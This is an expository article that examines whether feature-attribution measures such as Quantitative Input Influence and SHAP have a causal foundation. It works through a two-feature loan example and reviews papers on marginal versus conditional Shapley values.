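# Measures for explaining black-box models and whether they have a causal foundation

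## What explanation measures are and what a causal foundation would require

A black-box model is a program whose users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Deep neural networks are the standard example, but a bank's scoring system is also a black box to an applicant, however simple its code. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give reasons for the outputs of these programs, for example why an application failed or which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Many of its methods give each input feature (an age, an income, a pixel) a number, and people tend to assume that a feature with a large number caused the output.

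Critics doubt that the scores these measures produce can be read causally. A formula can rank features and satisfy appealing mathematical rules even if no one has shown that its output follows from a definition of cause. A causal foundation would consist of a stated definition of cause and a proof that the definition determines the measure.

### Explanation measures and evaluation metrics

Researchers use the word "measure" for two things. An explanation measure takes a model and an input and returns an explanation, which may be a number for each feature (a feature attribution), a selection of features, or a changed input that would have received a different output. An evaluation metric scores that explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, an explanation measure might return 0.9 for the bank balance and 0.1 for the credit score. A metric might then change the balance, run the model again,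 and give the explanation a high score if the decision flips.

Metrics for evaluating explanations have multiplied along with the explanation methods themselves. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. One reason there are so many metrics is that nobody can know the correct explanation without already knowing how the model reasons.

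The criticism applies to both explanation measures and the metrics used to grade them. A measure lacks a causal foundation if nobody has derived its scores from causes, and a metric lacks one if nobody has shown that it gives high grades to explanations that identify causes. Removing a feature usually means replacing its value with another, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns that the replacement may introduce artefacts or produce unrealistic inputs. If a measure and a metric both rely on the same replacement, the metric will tend to give the measure a high grade, so their agreement is not evidence that the replacement made sense.

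### A loan example

A small example makes arguments about causes easier to pin down. A bank's model uses two features. C is 1 if the applicant's credit score is high and 0 if it is low; B is 1 if the account balance is high and 0 if it is low. The model approves the loan only if both are 1.

| C (credit score) | B (balance) | Decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | approve | 0.4 |
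| 1 | 0 | reject | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | reject | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | reject | 0.4 |

Half of all applicants have a high score and half have a high balance. The two are correlated, since four in five applicants with a high balance also have a high score. The model approves 40% of applications.

The decision to explain is the model's rejection of an applicant with a good credit score (C = 1) and a low balance (B = 0). Most people would immediately blame the low balance. The case is useful because if a measure assigns the good credit score any contribution, for or against the rejection, we need to know what that number means.

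### Structural causal models and but-for causes

The structural causal model is the usual tool for making causal statements exact. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a form with two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the other variables. An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the loan model, C and B take their values from the application, and the decision A has the equation A = C × B.

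Intervening differs from observing. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he labels seeing, doing and imagining:

- Seeing: how likely is Y, given that X happens to have the value x? This is P(y | x).
- Doing: how likely is Y if somebody sets X to x? This is P(y | do(x)).
- Imagining: given what did happen, what would have happened had X been different?

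Information from a lower level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to predict what will happen if it doubles a price. It cannot do this from sales records alone, because earlier price rises happened under different circumstances.

In the loan table, observing a high balance and setting one give different approval rates. Among applicants who have a high balance, the approval rate is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If we instead overwrite the balance field with 1 on every application and leave the credit scores as they are, approval then depends only on C, which is 1 for half the applicants, so the rate is 0.5. The first rate is 0.3 higher because applicants with high balances tend to have good credit scores as well.

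At the level of imagining, people ask why one particular thing happened, and the oldest test for this comes from law. A defendant's act caused the injury if, but for the act, the injury would not have occurred. Halpern's formal version requires that X = x and the outcome both actually occurred, and that setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome. Work on model explanations extends this test from single variables to sets. A but-for cause is then a set of features whose values could be changed so that the output changes, where changing only some of them could not change it.

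The but-for test changes the rejected applicant's features one at a time. Changing B from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1), which the model approves. Changing C from 1 to 0 gives (0, 0), which the model still rejects. So B = 0 is the only but-for cause of the rejection, which agrees with common sense.

The but-for test sometimes conflicts with common sense. In a stock example that Halpern retells, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but without her throw, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Her throw therefore fails the test, though nearly everyone would call it the cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes how Halpern and Pearl's definitions all handle such cases: A causes B if A is a but-for cause of B under some suitable further condition. Deciding which conditions are suitable is the hard part, and Halpern's paper is the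 third attempt.

A second complication, which matters more for judging explanation measures, is that a feature can affect outcomes on average without causing a particular one. Setting C to 1 on every application raises the approval rate from 0.4 to 0.5, so a high credit score has a causal effect on approval, averaged over applicants, even though C = 1 did nothing to bring about this rejection. A measure that gives C a nonzero score may be tracking that average effect, and it would be unfair to call it non-causal for failing a but-for test it was not designed to pass. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that one definition of cause is the "right" one, and that the most one can do is show a definition to be useful. Whether a measure has a causal foundation therefore depends on the definition chosen, so the definition has to be stated.

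### Causation in the model and causation in the world

The interventions so far have been edits to an application form. Changing the balance on the form is different from putting money in the account, and a lot of confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish the two.

Model-level causation concerns how the inputs fed to the model determine its output, regardless of what caused those inputs. World-level causation concerns how the real quantities behind the inputs (the actual money and repayment record) affect one another and the outcome the model predicts. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the two by giving each feature one variable for its true value in the world and another for the value plugged into the algorithm. Normally the second copies the first, but a model-level intervention cuts this link and sets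 only the plugged-in value.

With the link cut, the mathematics becomes easy. Suppose one sets the inputs in some group T to the values x_T and lets the remaining inputs R vary as they usually do. Then

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)],

where f is the model and Y its output. In words: fix the chosen inputs, draw the others from their ordinary joint distribution, and average what the model returns. The figure of 0.5 for do(B = 1) came from this formula. Janzing and colleagues stress how little it presupposes. The only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output, and nobody disputes that about a computer program.

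Access to a black box is therefore enough to answer questions about how a model's inputs determine its output. Anyone who can enter any input and read the result can run a perfect experiment, because no hidden factor can affect both. For the loan model, four queries give the complete table of inputs and decisions. With thirty yes-or-no features, the table would take more than a billion queries, so in practice people sample and approximate. But queries don't reveal the model's inner workings. Two programs with the same table may compute it in different ways, and in a case like Suzy and Billy's, where the order of internal events matters, the inputs and output can be the same whichever rock struck first.

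Querying the model cannot always answer questions about the world, as two hypothetical towns show. In the first, banks report balances to the credit bureau, and a high balance raises a person's chance of a high score from 0.2 to 0.8. In the second, a good score brings cheaper credit, which lets people save, but adding money to an account does not change the score. With suitable numbers, both towns produce exactly the shares in the table above, and the bank runs the same model in both. If a benefactor filled everyone's account, approvals would rise to 80% in the first town, because higher balances would raise scores, but would reach only 50% in the second. No number of queries to the model would show an investigator which town the data came from.

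An actual experiment on balances would not settle everything either. Suppose that in the first town the score follows the balance for 60% of people, is high regardless for 20%, and is low regardless for 20%. Our applicant, with a high score and a low balance, must be in the "high regardless" group, so filling the account would win the loan. Now suppose that the score follows the balance for 80% of people and moves the opposite way for the other 20%, perhaps because they fill their accounts by borrowing. Every experiment on the town's population would give the same results as before, but the applicant would have to be in that 20%, so filling the account would lower the score and lose the loan again. Working out what would happen to this applicant requires the step from doing to imagining, for which Pearl says interventional information alone is not enough.

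*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all structural causal models and not only contrived ones, observational data do not determine interventional and counterfactual quantities. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same point to explanations. It argues that the change in a prediction when one alters an input is "inherently association" when read as a statement about the world, and works out the conditions under which that change still shows that a feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. Unrecorded features are among the things that limit this causal reading.

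Which level matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts an applicant whom a bank has turned down with a biologist who trains a model on gene activity in leukaemia patients. The applicant wants to know about the bank's model, whereas the biologist wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug and cares about the particular model only as a means to that. For the biologist's question, *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to different values in the world never changes the distribution of the outcome. A feature can pass or fail this test whether or not the model uses it. For example, a hospital model may rely heavily on a mark that technicians leave on X-rays. An explanation that reports this is correct about the model, even though the mark does not cause illness.

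### How the criticism developed

Yang, Du and Hu (2019) were early to criticize evaluations of explanations for ignoring causality. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, they surveyed the ways of grading explanations and listed the lack of a causal perspective first among their limitations. They wrote that most techniques involve no causal analysis, so an explanation with a good grade may still miss the true reasons for a prediction, because the influence of confounders (hidden factors that act on both the supposed cause and the effect) hasn't been blocked. They made this criticism in a single paragraph, without proof, and it is weaker than it first looks. They accepted that gradient and perturbation methods are special cases of the analysis of individual causal effects, and when an investigator sets a model's inputs directly, there is no confounder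 to block. Their other concern, that interactions between features can hide the importance of one of them, still applies at the model level.

Later in 2019, *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposed the System Causability Scale, where "causability" means the extent to which an explanation gives its user causal understanding. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanations helped them to understand causality and that they found no inconsistencies. The score is the total divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1. In the paper's example, one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated a well-known calculator of heart-disease risk and gave it 43 out of 50, or 0.86. The scale may well be a useful test of whether doctors feel that they understand, but it does not check whether what they understand is true. A fluent but false explanation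 could score highly, so a high score does not provide a causal foundation, however that is defined.

Explanation measures drew the same criticism in 2021. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira et al., 2021) reviewed algorithms that explain a decision by finding a changed input with a different result, and judged them "not grounded on a causal theoretical formalism". According to the review, the explanations they produce reflect spurious correlations. The distinction between levels matters here, because a finding that the loan model approves (1, 1) is a fact about what the model does with its inputs, not a spurious correlation. The criticism is serious if somebody passes the finding on as advice about what to change in life. *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms* (Cheng, Guo et al., 2022) listed the metrics in use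 for such explanations, including sparsity, proximity, diversity and speed. These measure how short, close, varied or quick the explanations are, and most of them can be computed without any notion of cause.

The most sweeping wording is in the first version of *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (September 2021), where Vignesh Viswanathan and Yair Zick wrote that none of the many measures in the literature had achieved a "provably causal take" on explainability. They proposed their own indices, which aggregate but-for causes. They granted that several earlier methods assign causal values to sets of features, but they objected that these methods then use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, to divide those values among single features.

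By the September 2023 version, with Gagan Biradar as first author, the sentence had been changed to say that none of the measures takes "an axiomatic approach to causal explainability". This is a much weaker claim. The original claim was that no earlier measure has a proof of causal content, which a single counterexample would refute. The average change in the model's output under do(C = 1), which is 0.1 in the loan example, comes close to being one, because it is an interventional effect by definition and the formula of Janzing and colleagues shows how to compute it. The new claim is only that nobody had written down the properties every fair summary of causes should have and then shown which formula satisfies them, and a measure can be causal without being derived that way.

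Axioms don't guarantee causal content either. The Shapley value's axioms govern how to divide a total, and they apply just as well when the total comes from correlations. The 2023 sentence could therefore be true whether half the measures in the literature had sound causal proofs or none did. People who quote the 2021 sentence as a finding about the whole field are relying on wording that the 2023 sentence replaced. The broader criticism persists, and *Position* (Karimi, 2026), its newest form, goes further than either sentence by holding that explanation requires the true causal model.

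### Four questions for each measure

The measures work so differently that a single verdict on the whole field is unlikely to be of much use. Asking the same questions about each measure separately is more informative.

1. Which causal system does the measure concern? It may be the model, with its inputs and output, or the world behind the inputs. Trouble starts when the calculation concerns the model and the advice drawn from it concerns the world.

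2. What intervention does it use? One needs to know which features change, to what values, and what happens to the rest. Setting the applicant's B to 1 while C stays at 1 gives certain approval. Setting B to 1 while C varies as in the population gives approval half the time. Some measures intervene on nothing and only condition on what they observe.

3. How does it aggregate? Many measures begin with a value function, which gives a number v(S) to each set S of features, and then apply an aggregation rule to get one score per feature. The numbers for the sets may be impeccable causal quantities while the rule that divides them has no causal justification at all.

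4. What has anyone proved about it? A theorem that only one formula satisfies certain axioms is about causes only if the axioms are. A stronger kind of result ties the scores themselves to a definition of cause, for instance by showing that a feature which belongs to no but-for cause always scores zero, as C = 1 would then have to do for the rejected applicant.

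## Quantitative Input Influence and SHAP

Quantitative Input Influence (QII) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) both score features by running a model on altered inputs and averaging the outputs. QII appeared in 2016 with a causal interpretation, and SHAP followed in 2017 with a justification from game theory. SHAP is now one of the most widely used explanation measures. In the loan example, one version of each gives identical scores. The extent to which those scores are causal depends on what values are given to the features left out of a calculation and how a joint effect is divided among single features.

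### Redrawing one input at random

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) introduces its measure with the example of a moving company that uses a program to screen job applicants. The inputs include gender and weight-lifting ability, which are correlated with each other and with being hired, so correlations cannot show which of them the program uses. Which one it uses matters legally, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

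An analyst can test whether a hiring program relies on gender or on lifting ability, which are correlated, by replacing each input with random values. Suppose the program approves 20% of the women who apply. Randomizing the gender on their applications leaves that rate unchanged, while randomizing their lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The program therefore relies on lifting ability, and gender only looked influential because of the correlation.

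In general, the influence of input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

X is an application, Uᵢ is a value of feature i picked at random from the population, independently of the rest of the application, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the application with its value of feature i replaced by Uᵢ. Q, the quantity of interest, can be any number that describes the program's behaviour, such as the approval rate for women, the gap in approval rates between two groups, or the decision on one person.

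For the rejected loan applicant, who has a good credit score (C = 1) and a low balance (B = 0), Q is the probability of approval, which starts at 0.

- Redrawing C gives (1, 0) or (0, 0). The model rejects both, so the influence of C is 0 − 0 = 0.
- Redrawing B gives (1, 0) or (1, 1), each half the time. The model approves (1, 1), so the influence of B is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The minus sign means that the applicant's own balance does worse than a random one would.

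These scores agree with the but-for test for a general reason. Datta and colleagues also define a variant that equals the probability that redrawing feature i changes the decision. This probability is above zero exactly when some value found in the population would, on its own, have changed the decision, which is the condition for a single feature to be a but-for cause. The variant therefore has a causal foundation for single features. A score's size is less informative. If 90% of applicants had high balances, B would score −0.9 instead of −0.5, even though the bank's rule and this applicant would be the same.

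### From single inputs to the Shapley value

Redrawing one input at a time misses joint effects. If a model rejects an applicant with a low score and a low balance, and would approve the loan only if both changed, each feature gets zero influence. Such cases are common in real data. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the Adult data set, US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of them, every feature had zero influence.

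They therefore defined the influence of a set S as the change in Q when all the features in S are redrawn from their joint distribution. For our applicant, redrawing both features produces a random application, which the model approves 40% of the time, so the set scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. If the features were drawn independently instead, (1, 1) would come up only a quarter of the time, and the set would score −0.25.

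The marginal influence of a feature i is the amount it adds to the influence of a set S, ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S). For C, this amount depends on which features are already in the set. Redrawing C changes nothing while B stays low, but if B has already been redrawn, also redrawing C changes the total from −0.5 to −0.4, so C adds 0.1.

To get one number per feature, the paper averages these additions with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group. Imagine the members walking into a room in random order, each receiving whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. The Shapley value is a member's expected payment:

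φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, n is the number of members, and v(S) is what the set S earns. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two features there are only two orders, each with weight ½. Using the influence of a set as v, C scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, and B scores ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × (−0.4) = −0.45.

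Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies these four axioms:

- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every set receive the same.
- Dummy: a member who adds nothing to any set receives nothing.
- Efficiency: the payments add up to what the whole group earns.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each member's payments add up too.

Datta and colleagues concede that additivity "makes little intuitive sense" for influence. They prefer H. P. Young's 1985 characterization, which keeps symmetry and efficiency and adds monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its score must be at least as high in the first game.

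All of these conditions concern how to divide a total. The paper says that the choice of aggregation rule reflects a normative view about which contributions to count. It discusses two alternatives, the Banzhaf index and the Deegan-Packel index. The Banzhaf index weights all sets equally, and its scores need not add up to the total. The Deegan-Packel index considers only the smallest sets that can change the outcome.

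In an earlier paper, *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, the same group (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) found that Shapley's axioms do not automatically carry over to features. A player in a game is either present or absent, but a feature can take several values. The group also required that relabelling a feature's values should not change any score, and proved that, together with this requirement, symmetry, dummy and additivity force every score to be zero.

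The proof starts with classifiers that accept exactly one combination of feature values. By symmetry, feature i must get the same score in each of them. Adding up one such classifier for each value of feature i, with the other features fixed, gives a classifier that ignores i, so i is a dummy and scores zero. That zero is a sum of equal scores, so each of them must be zero. Every classifier is a sum of one-combination classifiers, so i scores zero in every classifier.

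Replacing additivity with another axiom yields a measure that counts how often changing a feature on its own changes the classification, which is how often the feature passes a but-for test. Axioms can therefore lead to a causal measure, but the familiar ones do not guarantee it.

### Experiments on income and arrest data

Datta and colleagues tested QII on mock-ups of two real uses. They used the Adult data for credit decisions. For predictive policing, they built a classifier that predicts arrests from a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984.

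They first trained four kinds of classifier on each data set, once with gender as an input and once without. Removing gender hardly changed the correlation between gender and the decisions. For logistic regression on the income data it went from 0.218 to 0.215, and for one of the arrest classifiers it even rose, from 0.247 to 0.260. The average influence of gender in these two cases was 0.036 and 0.149 when gender was an input, and zero when it was not. The zeros follow from the definition of influence, so they are not evidence for QII. The experiment does show that correlation is a poor indicator of whether a classifier has access to gender.

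In a second test, the researchers knew the answer in advance. They assigned people random ZIP codes, marked some of the codes as discriminatory, and gave a negative result to everyone from a protected group who had one of those codes. As they increased the share of discriminatory codes in the income data, the influence of gender rose almost linearly, and the influence of marital status, previously the top feature, fell.

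Quantitative Input Influence can also measure how much each input contributes to the gap in outcomes between groups. In the income classifier, marital status contributed more than sex to the gap between men and women. An auditor can use this measure to find a proxy, a permitted input that stands in for a forbidden one. The measure gives no score to inputs that the program ignores.

"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" includes reports that use Shapley scores to explain individual classifications. "Mr. X" had capital gains of over $14,000, but the classifier put him in the low-income class, which happens to only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000. Marital status, relationship and education had the largest scores against him, rather than ethnicity or country of origin, which he might have suspected. "Mr. Z" had no history of drug use or smoking, but the policing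 classifier still predicted an arrest, and race, birth year and gender had the highest scores.

"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" concludes that this classifier actively uses race. That follows from the scores, because a feature the classifier ignores would get zero. But the scores don't show that a different race on the form would have changed the result for Mr. Z. Our applicant's credit score also gets a nonzero Shapley score, and changing it alone would not change the result. To find out whether race made the difference for Mr. Z, one would have to edit the race field and run the classifier again.

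### SHAP and the features left out

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a simple model of the original model: a base value φ₀ plus a score φᵢ for each feature that is present. They require three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the scores add up to the original model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They prove, building on Young's result, that only the Shapley value has all three properties.

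The theorem takes the value function as given. It settles how to divide the numbers v(S), but one still has to decide what a model's output is when some features are absent, since most models cannot run on half an application. Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional expectation

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average output among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S.

This is hard to compute, because it requires knowing how the missing features are distributed for every possible set of known ones. So they simplified by assuming that the features are independent, and filled in the missing values from the data at large:

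v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where R stands for the remaining features. This is the marginal expectation. One of their algorithms, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the scores at once by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for many different sets.

SHAP was defined with a conditional value function, but much of the software computed a marginal one. The two agree only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and real features rarely are. Some researchers tried to approximate the conditional version more closely, while others thought the marginal version had been the right quantity all along.

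### Why the marginal expectation is an intervention

Janzing and colleagues belong to the second camp. They argue from a proof about model-level causation, using their distinction between true and plugged-in values.

1. The intervention do(X_T = x_T) sets only the inputs in T. The remaining inputs, X_R, are still copies of the true values.
2. Typing something into a program does not change the person it describes, so the true values keep their usual distribution. The remaining inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution too, including any correlations among themselves.
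3. The program is also unchanged. Averaging its output Y over the remaining inputs gives E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)], which is the marginal expectation.

Conditioning would fail at step 2, because observing an applicant's good credit score is evidence about the balance, whereas typing a good score into the form is not. Janzing and colleagues note that the QII paper contained all these ideas at least implicitly.

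Conditional and marginal expectations give different scores for the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two are always equal, and we want to explain the output when both are 1. The average output is ½. Let v({2}) be the expected output when only x₂ is given. Under conditional expectations, knowing that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1. Adding x₂ therefore raises the expected output by ½ if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its score, the average over the two orders, is ¼. The score for x₁ is also ¼, although x₁ alone determines the output. Under marginal expectations, setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change the distribution of x₁, so v({2}) = ½ and x₂ scores zero.

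A feature that the model never reads can have a nonzero Shapley value without violating the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function v and not to the model. Such a feature still contributes to v if it carries information about another feature.

The paper's experiments are weaker evidence than its proof. Janzing and colleagues used linear models with coefficients αⱼ and took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct score, which for a linear model is the marginal SHAP score. On simulated data and on smartphone motion data, they found that marginal SHAP came closer to this score than conditional SHAP did. The experiments therefore compare the sampling error of marginal SHAP with the distance between the marginal and conditional definitions.

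The proof also covers only the model. It makes no assumptions about how the data arose, so marginal expectations can answer causal questions about what the program does without them. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations and become causal only under such assumptions, which is too strong for marginal expectations when the question is about the program, but right for questions about the world. Cheng and colleagues prove that the average effect of switching an input identifies the direct causes of a real outcome if, among other things, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, every cause is recorded, and no input is an effect of the outcome. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead builds a causal graph of the world into the scores.

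### SHAP scores for the loan applicant

Each row of this table fixes some features at the applicant's values and averages the model's output over the others.

| Features fixed | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second row differs. When a good credit score is typed in, the balance is high half the time, but four in five people who actually have a good score have a high balance.

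The marginal scores are:

- C: ½ × (0.5 − 0.4) + ½ × (0 − 0) = +0.05
- B: ½ × (0 − 0.4) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.45

The conditional scores are:

- C: ½ × (0.8 − 0.4) + ½ × (0 − 0) = +0.20
- B: ½ × (0 − 0.4) + ½ × (0 − 0.8) = −0.60

Both pairs of scores add up to −0.4, the difference between this applicant's result (0) and the average (0.4). The marginal scores always equal the Shapley version of QII. QII redraws the features in S and SHAP redraws the features outside S, so they make the same comparisons in the opposite order, and averaging over all orders removes the difference.

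| Measure | C (credit score) | B (balance) |
|---|---|---|
| QII, one input at a time | 0 | −0.5 |
| QII with the Shapley value, or marginal SHAP | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| Conditional SHAP | +0.20 | −0.60 |

Three quarters of the credit score's +0.20 comes from its correlation with balances. Applicants with good scores tend to have high balances, and a high balance helps, but the bank knows that this applicant's balance is low. Someone who read the +0.20 as the effect of the credit score inside the bank's program would overstate even the marginal figure fourfold.

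### The case for conditional expectations

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general, because marginal scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data". They ran one experiment for each.

In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, set the top ones to their average values one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with marginal scores than with conditional ones. This was expected because the marginal score in a linear model is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a real borrower should trust the explanation.

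The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes as the true causes, simulated a drug response by summing those genes' activity and adding noise, and fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit across correlated genes. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the dropped genes get a marginal score of zero even when one of them is a true cause.

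That helps a biologist who wants a list of candidates to test. It does not make conditional expectations causal, because genes that are merely correlated with a cause also get credit. In Pearl's terms, conditioning is "seeing" rather than "doing". Chen and colleagues also found that marginal scores can take account of the correlations too, if the regression spreads its coefficients over correlated genes.

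Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that two models that behave identically on all realistic inputs should get the same explanation, and that only conditional scores ensure this. They trained a network on the Adult data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Marginal SHAP gave sex a score of zero in the second version, while conditional SHAP explained both versions similarly.

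The authors see this as a flaw in marginal scores, because the second model can be as biased as the first. Datta and colleagues had presented the same behaviour as a strength, arguing that a program that does not use the gender field should get zero for it. I don't fully agree with either view. The zero correctly describes what happens when someone edits that field, but it is dangerous if an auditor takes it to mean that the model treats men and women alike.

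Frye and colleagues also show that when a model predicts perfectly, the conditional value of a set of features is the probability of the outcome given those features, so conditional scores measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this on a survey of drug use, with ten yes-or-no answers as features. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages matched the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten features.

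Conditional scores depend on which features one includes in the list, even redundant ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes this practical problem. Suppose the bank's form records the balance twice, in dollars and in euros, and the model ignores the second entry. The credit score's conditional score then drops from +0.20 to about +0.13, and each of the two balance entries gets about −0.27, even though no decision has changed. With marginal scores, the extra entry gets zero and the other scores stay the same.

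### Unrealistic inputs

Marginal expectations have a different weakness. They fill in missing values without regard to the known ones, which can create impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, the third being the product of the other two. If one fixes the first two and draws the third at random, it will almost certainly not equal their product. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but that output still enters the average.

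Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional SHAP on simulated data. Each point had 20 features that normally agreed, apart from some noise. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features took the opposite value. A detector learned to identify these outliers without error. An explanation counted as wrong if those five features did not get the five highest scores. Marginal SHAP was wrong a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds of the time with the most, and conditional SHAP did far better. Marginal SHAP mixes features from different points, and this had created new outliers, which the detector flagged. The criterion for a correct explanation comes from how the data arose rather than from how the detector works, which somewhat favours conditional SHAP, but the artificial outliers are a real defect of marginal SHAP.

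It is also a security problem. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited it in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to make classifiers that discriminate by race or gender look harmless in their SHAP explanations.

The marginal expectation is still causal when it includes inputs no applicant will ever have, because a program has an output for every input it accepts, and an average over those outputs is the effect of an intervention on the program. But a regulator who asks whether a bank discriminates wants to know about the applications people send, and a causal answer about a different set of inputs can mislead as badly as a correlation.

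One can choose the replacement values more carefully. Datta and colleagues allowed any distribution, including a single reference person, which suits the question "why was I rejected when she was approved?" If the reference is an approved applicant with C = 1 and B = 1, the model's output starts at 1. Substituting our applicant's credit score leaves the output unchanged, and substituting the low balance lowers it to 0, in either order. C therefore scores 0 and B scores −1, as the but-for test would suggest. The scores now depend on the choice of reference person, and with many features, mixtures of two real people can still be unrealistic.

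### Fair shares and causes

Marginal SHAP averages the effects of model-level interventions. The credit score has two such effects. Fixing C = 1 raises the approval rate by 0.1 when the balance varies and does not change it when the balance is low. Both effects are facts about the bank's program, which leaves the question of how to weight them.

Suppose we give weight w to the order in which C comes first and 1 − w to the order in which B comes first. The credit score then gets 0.1w and the balance gets −0.4 − 0.1w. If w is 0, the credit score gets 0, which agrees with the but-for test for this applicant. If w is 1, it gets 0.1, the average effect of a good credit score across the population. Each of these values answers a definite causal question. Shapley's axioms require w = ½, which gives the credit score 0.05. That is a fair division of the total, but I know of no definition of cause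 that singles it out.

The nonzero score for C depends on marginal SHAP's value function, which is based on average outputs. Suppose instead that v(S) is 1 if changing the features in S could reverse the decision, and 0 otherwise. Then C adds nothing to any set, so the dummy axiom gives it a score of zero. The Shapley value can therefore reflect the fact that a feature is not part of any but-for cause, provided that the value function is defined in terms of but-for causes.

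With more features, the mismatch can reverse a ranking. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the output but no longer would if any value were dropped. For our applicant, the only such rule is B = 0, so the credit score is irrelevant. In general, a feature appears in an irreducible rule exactly when it belongs to a but-for cause, because a set of values guarantees the output only if it includes at least one feature from every but-for cause. The paper proves that for functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, irrelevant features can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones.

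People also cannot use a SHAP score to work out which way to change an input. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0. Someone at x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and because there is only one feature, its SHAP score is also 2. Raising x further would lower the output, even though the large positive score might suggest doing so. The axioms do not cause this problem, since with one feature there is no credit to divide. The problem arises because the score compares the person's output with the average, while someone deciding what to change needs to know how the output would differ from its current value. A separate impossibility theorem shows that this kind of inference is unreliable more generally, for SHAP and other methods.

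Viswanathan and Zick's objection to dividing causal values with the Shapley value therefore applies to QII and to marginal SHAP. It does not show that these measures lack causal content, since the values they divide are effects of interventions on the model. Zick co-wrote the QII paper five years earlier, and that paper already described the choice of how to divide these values as normative.

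## Shapley values that use a causal graph of the world

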